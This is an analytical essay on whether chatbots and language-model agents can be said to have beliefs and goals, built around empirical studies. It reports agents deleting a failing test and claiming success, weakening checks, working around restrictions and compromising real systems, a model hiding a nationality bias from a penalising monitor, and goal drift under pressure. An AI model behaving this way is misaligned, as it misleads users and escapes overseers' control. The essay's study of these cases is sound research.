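We would often predict the same behaviour from a chatbot whether we describe it as role-playing or as having beliefs. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions. We would expect that answer whether we say the chatbot has a false belief or, as Shanahan and colleagues would, that it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

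### A thread of conversation

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposed that we are talking to something tied to a single conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the alternatives that Chalmers rejected. He rejected the network by itself because it is just a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them. He rejected any particular computer because each one serves many users and a conversation can move between them. A company can even switch networks mid-conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to. That leaves a *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before.

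Chalmers ascribes *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* to such threads. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A programmer can then ask, without first settling what belief is, whether a chatbot quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use.

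Chalmers admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. By the same standard, a thermostat could quasi-want a warm room, so the term doesn't help us decide whether something really wants anything.

Congdon objects that a single instruction to act as a villain reverses a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. An instruction to act as a Python interpreter and output only code removes its personality. He thinks something this easy to displace is a prediction that depends on context, not a psychological state. Chalmers anticipated a similar complaint and replied that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for us to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to a chatbot, even if it has none on some subjects.

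The objection counts heavily against ascribing the assistant's preferences to the network, but less against ascribing them to the character, because we can say the villain is a new character with different preferences.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who published an interpretationist study in 2025 of what ChatGPT wants, also reject looking for one set of wants per network. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein says they treat each conversation as its own agent with its own beliefs and desires. They consider these desires real, not merely "as if". He thinks desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them.

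Treating each conversation with a chatbot as a separate agent avoids contradictions between conversations, but each agent's wants are then harder to establish, because a short conversation contains very little behaviour. What a chatbot told you yesterday is evidence about the agent you are talking to today only because the same training produced both.

### Two players or four minds

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, because a data centre in Vancouver may process one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the written record to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They locate the character in the exchange between user and network, so the number of computers doesn't matter. If you scold the assistant for being condescending,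 it may apologise more readily later, whichever machine produces the apology.

Keeling and Street compare a chatbot with a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who follows her everywhere. Callum can predict the queen's next outburst from her desire for order at court, and nobody could predict it from Roberta's neurons. But they deny that the queen has a mind. Roberta's and Callum's minds are enough to explain everything that could be explained by adding minds for the queen and the bard, because Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the queen behaves. The two-mind account also works when Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules.

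They argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the network has no unified psychology of its own. So they think the simplest account has two minds, the user's and the character's. They also deny that the user simply imagines the character, as the castaway Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. But two users who expect a chatbot to refuse a request can both turn out to be wrong.

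This shows that users have a pattern to discover, but not that the character has a mind. The queen's outbursts would correct two spectators' predictions in the same way, yet Keeling and Street say that she has no mind. Their case therefore rests on the absence of a player. But a network might represent a character's wants, as a novelist's notes do, without either the network or the character wanting anything. Keeling and Street could appeal to interpretationism in reply, but they only assume it for the sake of argument.

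### Four possible goals

People have suggested at least four goals for chatbots: predicting the next word, pleasing the people who rate the answers, being helpful, and playing a character. In an ordinary conversation, all four would lead us to expect a polite and useful reply. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Goal | The user insists on something false | The user asks it to play a villain | The text isn't a conversation |
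|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Says whatever usually follows such a remark | Writes what villains usually say | Continues in the same style |
| Pleasing raters | Agrees, if raters like agreement | Plays along, if raters like it | No clear prediction |
| Being helpful | Corrects the user | Plays along unless it would do harm | Looks for a way to help |
| Playing a character | Does what that character would do | Speaks and reasons as the villain | Continues without the assistant |

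A chatbot probably doesn't want to predict the next word. If it wanted its predictions to come true and could choose the words itself, its best strategy would be to repeat one word forever. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use that brain to take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, prediction shaped the network but needn't be the chatbot's goal.

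There is some evidence for each of the other three. Congdon mentions a version of GPT-4o from early 2025 that was notorious for flattering its users, as we would expect if its goal were to please them. Most chatbots correct plain mistakes, which fits a goal of being helpful. But Keeling and Street cite evidence that networks behave much as they did before post-training when the text isn't a conversation. This fits playing a character better than a general desire to help.

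The best evidence for the character comes from what happens when developers change the training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest asking what sort of person would give the answers a network is learning to give. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to write code with security holes in response to simple requests. The network then expressed a desire to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the malice didn't appear, since any helpful person might write such code on request. Another network learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and began to say that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

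A rule such as "writes insecure code" predicts none of this, so ascribing beliefs and desires to the character does help us predict what the chatbot will do. The fit isn't perfect, though. Marks and colleagues describe a chatbot that was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No" and then corrected itself. They attribute this to the network playing its character badly. They are also unsure whether the character accounts for everything a chatbot pursues, or whether the network could have aims of its own that the character serves.

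Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence proves. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and acting implies intention, so chatbots have all three. A critic can deny that chatbots answer questions in the full sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that our habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good evidence that language models represent the world. They are less sure that the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to explain their outputs by goals, and they leave the question open.

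### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure this stability in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a selection, several times each and with the options in both orders.

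They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for the fact that a model doesn't always give the same answer. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose a model's average utilities are 0 for tidying a spreadsheet, 1 for writing a poem and 2 for writing a novel, and every variance is 0.5. It should then choose the poem over the spreadsheet 84% of the time, and the novel over the poem 84% of the time. The formula also predicts that it will choose the novel over the spreadsheet 98% of the time, and we can check this by asking.

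A utility function can't fit choices that go round in a circle, such as preferring the poem to the spreadsheet, the novel to the poem, and the spreadsheet to the novel. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three. Mazeika and colleagues found that circles became rarer as models got larger, with a rate below 1% for the largest. When they asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

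These results rule out random answers, but consistency isn't enough to show that a model wants anything. A program that always picked the longer description would never prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and its utility function would be length. Asking in both orders also hides choices that change with the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so the method treats it as indifferent between them.

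Other researchers found much less consistency. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested leading models on questions about cultural values. The models' answers changed with how the questions were presented, and a model's position on some values was a poor predictor of its position on others. This is a serious problem for predicting a model's behaviour from its stated preferences. By contrast, Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous (2025), that its Claude 4 models had "consistent behavioral preferences" across several experiments. The clearest was avoiding tasks that could contribute to harm.

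These findings are compatible if a few broad preferences are stable and many narrower ones aren't. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, would not trust even the broad ones. He compares a neural network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program could get the next answer wrong however many it has already got right, and he thinks a small change to a network's input might likewise change its output completely. This is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's preferences for safety. The preferences could still help us predict what it does, just as we predict people, sometimes wrongly, without a theory of every neuron.

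Looking inside the network hasn't yet settled the matter. Keeling and Street report a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns of activity that correspond to the emotion at work at a given point in a dialogue. The patterns didn't themselves track any one speaker's feelings, though the network could apparently do so by looking back over them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that finding an internal state that does the job of a desire is fragile evidence that the model has that desire, unless we also study how the model behaves outside the experiment.

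### Beliefs that change with the prompt

A chatbot's beliefs are also hard to establish. This is a problem for building a deception detector, which needs clear examples of deception, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on the speaker's beliefs and aims. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda take a pragmatic view of belief based on the intentional stance. They don't require a belief to be any particular thing inside the network, but they still find it hard to say what a chatbot believes.

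They use the example of a dog to show what evidence would help. The dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. We can test a chatbot in a similar way by changing its instructions and seeing whether its behaviour changes to suit them.

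Changing a chatbot's instructions may change what it seems to believe. Suppose it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, where the instructions describe a different situation. It might be lying in the second, or it might be sincere in both. If the instructions tell it to play a liar, it might intend to deceive someone or merely be taking part in a story. Smith and colleagues suspect that in the worst case there may be no fact about which description is right.

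The dog is easier to test because it stays the same dog, with much the same beliefs, when its owner frowns.

### What a stated preference adds

Saying that a chatbot "continues the text as such a character would" still relies on preferences, because nobody can say what a character would do without knowing what the character wants. It therefore doesn't make the chatbot's preferences redundant in the way the switching rule makes a thermostat's redundant. The descriptions that do without beliefs and goals are statistics about words, which predict conversations badly, and the network's billions of numbers, which nobody can use without running the network. Ascribing wants to the character predicts far better than any usable description that leaves them out.

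A chatbot's stated preference adds much less. Anyone who knows that the character is a friendly, bookish assistant already expects it to choose the poem. If you tell the chatbot to play an accountant who loves spreadsheets, it will probably choose the spreadsheet, and someone who had concluded that the network itself wanted to write poems would be wrong.

A stated preference tells us more if we couldn't have guessed it from the character the chatbot plays. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries well above lives in others, which we wouldn't expect of a helpful assistant. If a preference like this stayed the same when the questions were reworded, and predicted what the system did when its choices had consequences, we would have learned something new about the system. So far, the stable preferences are mostly ones already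 in the description of the character, such as avoiding harm.

It is still unclear whether anyone actually has the wants we ascribe to the character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story, continued by a language model, in which David secretly wants the job that his former colleague Linda is applying for. We can predict that he will give her a lukewarm reference, even though no one actually wants the job. Unlike David, the assistant responds to what real people do. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send emails, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character that does so begins to look "a little moot".

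## A language-model agent working at a task

In a *language-model agent*, a program connects a language model to tools, so the model's outputs can change files, run programs or fill in forms on websites. A chatbot can say that it prefers poems without ever having to act on that preference, but an agent's actions give an observer far more behaviour to compare with an ascribed goal than a short conversation does.

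Suppose a theatre's ticketing program charges children full price, and someone asks an agent to repair it. The program comes with 42 tests, each of which runs a small part of it and checks the result. The model receives the request and a list of the commands it may use, and it outputs the command that runs the tests. The program surrounding the model runs them and adds to the text that 41 tests passed and one returned £10 instead of £5. The model receives the updated text and outputs a command to open the file that calculates prices. It then changes a line and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it writes a summary for the user and the loop ends. The model usually stays the same during the job, so the information gathered along the way is in the growing text.

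### A missing file

Suppose the pricing file isn't in the expected folder. Anyone who thinks the agent wants the tests to pass will expect it to look for the file. It might list the other folders, search for the name of the pricing function, or check an earlier version of the program. If the tests can't run because the testing software isn't installed, they will expect the agent to install it or find another way to run the tests. They can't predict which method it will choose, just as nobody could predict how Bennett's hunter would go after the next rabbit.

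The simplest alternative to ascribing a goal to the agent is to describe it as following a fixed routine: it runs the tests, opens the file that the error points to, edits it, and runs the tests again. For an easy repair, we can predict the agent's behavior as well from the routine as from the goal. But when the file is missing, the routine lets us predict only that the agent will fail to open it, not what it will do next. Ascribing a goal therefore helps us predict more about the agent than the routine does, whereas ascribing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing to what we can predict from its switching rule.

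The agent also seems to meet Bennett's unity condition, although it receives and produces only text, which could be seen as having one sense and one kind of movement. The messages "no such file" and "£10 instead of £5" have nothing in common as strings of letters, but both are evidence that the tests won't pass yet. A person at a keyboard also moves little more than her fingers. The agent's methods didn't come together by luck, because developers commonly train such agents on many programming tasks and reward success, so we can expect it to have methods that we haven't seen.

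A second rival description is harder to rule out. A sceptic could say that the agent does whatever usually comes next in records of programmers at work. Programmers who can't find a file usually search for it, so this description also predicts the search. It relies on the programmers' goals but doesn't imply that the agent shares them. To tell the two descriptions apart, we need a case in which the usual next step no longer serves the goal we ascribe to the agent.

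### Passing the tests and doing the job

"It wants the tests to pass" is also only one of several goals that fit a successful repair. The others lead us to expect different things when the job goes badly:

| What the agent wants | It can't get one test to pass | A restriction blocks its way |
|---|---|---|
| The program to work | Leaves the test in place and keeps looking for the fault | Looks for a way round |
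| The tests to pass | May delete the test or make it easier | Looks for a way round |
| The user to think the job is done | Hides the failure | Looks for a way round, or claims success anyway |
| To do the job only in ways the user allows | Reports the failure | Stops and asks |

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to update a set of tests after a change to a program. The agent couldn't convert one of the tests, so it deleted it. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside them.

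This fits the third row best. Zhang used a language model to grade 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for "apparent success-seeking", the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's term for creating a false impression of success. In a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, and in 1.9% the agent seriously weakened the checks on its work without permission. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

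These rates don't measure how often an agent that has failed will pretend to have succeeded, since the totals include sessions in which nothing went wrong. An agent that has learned to end every job with a list of ticked items might also produce one after deleting a test, without aiming to mislead anybody. We could check this by telling the agent that the user will count the tests. If it wants the user to think the job is done, it should now mention the deletion or put the test back, whereas if it is only following a habit, it should produce the same list.

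### Ability and effort

An agent that leaves a program broken may have been unable to repair it, or may not have tried very hard. Everitt and colleagues separated these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by scoring how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

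A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, a model has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. Averaging 16 readings would cut the typical error to a quarter.

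To find out how well each model could do, the experimenters first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 16.8 cm but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

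In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the experimenters replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

The experimenters tested eight models in the spring of 2025. Several used their full ability when they only had to work out how to divide the blocks, but none clearly did so in the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect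 at building towers that someone else had specified, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the towers.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was mostly the same when the experimenters made a tower collapse and watched whether the model would rebuild it. One model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap. How much of its ability a model uses therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, at least when it is stacking blocks.

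The score covers only the goal in the instructions. If developers have also trained a model to finish promptly, taking one reading may be a reasonable compromise between two goals rather than a sign that the model only weakly wants the instructed one. The method also assumes that models try hard at the short tasks. If a model didn't, it would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high.

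A thermostat would score 1, because it uses its only ability every time. The measure therefore can't show that something has a goal, only how much effort goes into a goal that is already assumed.

Users face the same question about ability when an agent disappoints them. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes a developer who complained that Anthropic's Claude models "try to sabotage the work" when people use them for AI research. A spokesman for Anthropic replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers while a model is in use, but had limited some AI research skills when it trained the latest model. On the developer's account, the model can do the work and wants it to fail. If the spokesman is right, some of the failures may be due to lack of skill. Testing the model on the difficult steps alone would help to distinguish the two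 explanations, though a model intent on sabotage might fail those too.

### Emails to a fund manager

An agent's instructions are part of the text it works from, but may be only a tiny part after a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep pursuing the goal in their instructions as this text grows. They cited Dennett's intentional stance as their reason for looking only at behaviour and making no claims about inner states.

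Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the fund, while emails and news articles favoured another, such as profit. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals. The experimenters recorded the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its instructions, with and without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the agent had a *goal drift* of 0.2.

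When the instructions only stated the goal, agents meant to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents meant to reduce emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. They drifted much less when the instructions added that this was their "one and only goal".

The agents may have hardly wanted what their instructions told them to want, or the observer may have ascribed too narrow a goal to them. The emails worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by explaining how a change would benefit pension funds, which supports the second reading. Developers train these models to be helpful, so an agent that gives in to such an email may be pursuing one broad goal quite steadily.

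This explanation fits the second experiment less well. There, the agents' instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested new money as instructed in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell its old shares. The other agents were also worse at selling the wrong shares than at buying the right ones.

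Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the profit-seeking period. When they replaced it with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Agents apparently tend to go on doing whatever they have been doing, but the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

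If it is right, we have a case where the goal and the sceptic's rival explanation lead to different predictions. As long as an agent's instructions stay the same, "it wants to reduce emissions" and "it repeats what it did last time" both predict the same steady purchases, even when the agent receives emails with arguments against them. When the agent has to change course, only the explanation based on the goal predicts that it will. In that situation, the rival explanation predicted GPT-4o mini's behaviour better, while the goal was the better predictor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and the experimenters warned that their test was already too easy to compare stronger models.

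An agent can also pursue a means out of habit when it no longer serves the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers had a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, move around a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to its performance. Assuming that the agent wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts its behaviour very well, but the remaining errors make more sense if keys attract it whether or not they are useful.

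Newer agents are still sensitive to what they take a task to be about. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions during long jobs. All six behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a false account of the purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. The agents needn't have changed their goals for this to happen, just as someone who wants to do well in an exam will write different answers if misled about the subject.

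A thermostat's goal is much more stable than an agent's. An email can't change it, and a year of heating doesn't make the thermostat slow to stop when summer comes. This is because only the temperature of its sensor and the position of its dial affect what it does. Almost anything in the text can affect what an agent does next, which allows it to find a missing file but also allows an email to divert it.

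### Working around a restriction

Agents sometimes pursue a task further than anyone wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October 2026 and earlier in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they shouldn't have. The company judged the effects minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

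We would expect an agent with any of the first three goals in the table above to look for a way round a restriction, so this behaviour counts only against the fourth, doing the job in permitted ways. Completing the assigned task is the obvious goal to ascribe, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent wanted the result itself or wanted to appear successful. Because the company was reporting unintended actions, we can't tell from its cases how often the models met a restriction and stopped.

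Anthropic had ascribed this goal to its models before the October cases. In July it disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September Anthropic wrote that the models in these incidents had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they were given, and had sometimes tried to stop.

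A mistaken belief that everything around them was simulated can't fully explain those models' behavior. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still attacked, so solving the exercise evidently counted for more than avoiding the harm.

This account explained one set of incidents and turned out to fit another. Unlike the lectern's love of the civilised world, it wasn't made up to fit the October cases. Anyone who had accepted it in September could have predicted that Claude would look for ways around other obstacles, but it wasn't a forecast that somebody wrote down and then checked, and at least one of the October cases took place in July, before Anthropic had published any of this.

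Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, so a real forecast is now possible. If the new models come to want to stay within their permissions, they should also stop at kinds of restriction that never appeared in training, whereas models that have only learned to stop at familiar restrictions will probably work around unfamiliar ones.

### Forecasts for new situations

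Forecasts of this kind matter particularly to people who study the risks of AI, because they worry about what a powerful system might do in circumstances nobody has observed. One objection to relying on the intentional stance is that an ascribed goal only summarizes what a system has done so far. To expect the same pattern in new circumstances, we need a reason to think it will continue, such as knowledge of the system's inner mechanism or of what its training tends to produce.

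The thermostat example supports this objection. The thermostat's goal predicts its behavior perfectly until someone replaces the heater with a cooler. After that, only the switching rule predicts what it will do.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example of the same problem in a language model. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They secretly rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a second program penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the second program did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly. Both explanations fit everything it did in training. But if someone removed the second program and told the model so, a model that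 had been hiding its reasons might start to mention nationality openly, while one acting on reflex would continue as before.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who discuss this example, expect that it was a reflex. They infer this from how narrow the model's training was, not from its behaviour. Testing the model with changed instructions, as they suggest for chatbots, requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but someone has to think of the right changes.

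Defenders of the stance can reply that ascriptions were always meant to hold in new situations as well as summarize past behavior, and that we should replace any that don't. On this view, evidence about mechanisms helps us choose between ascriptions, but we still predict behavior by asking what something with the ascribed beliefs and goals would do.

The grid experiments suggest how the two kinds of evidence can work together. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly matched this map. An observer who sees only a wrong move can't tell whether the agent is mistaken about where the goal is or is after something else. With the map, the observer can check whether the move makes sense given where the agent apparently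 took the goal to be. The probes therefore offer a modest independent way to settle part of an agent's psychology before inferring the rest, which Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone can't provide.

Probes of this kind are also useful if an agent has a reason to mislead its observers. A system with an unwanted goal might behave well during tests because that would help it later. Its good behaviour would then fit both the unwanted goal and the one its developers intended, and more tests of the same sort wouldn't show which it had. But reading a plan to deceive is far harder than reading a map of a small grid, and Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can check a detector for such plans without examples known to be deceptive.

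Predictions based on an agent's goals are therefore less reliable the newer the situation is. People can safely predict that a coding agent will try another way if a file is missing, because they have watched such agents meet thousands of similar obstacles. But the agent's success with missing files is very little evidence that it will try another way if its developers decide to switch it off, since an agent that wanted a working program and an agent that wanted to do only what its users allow would both have found the file.
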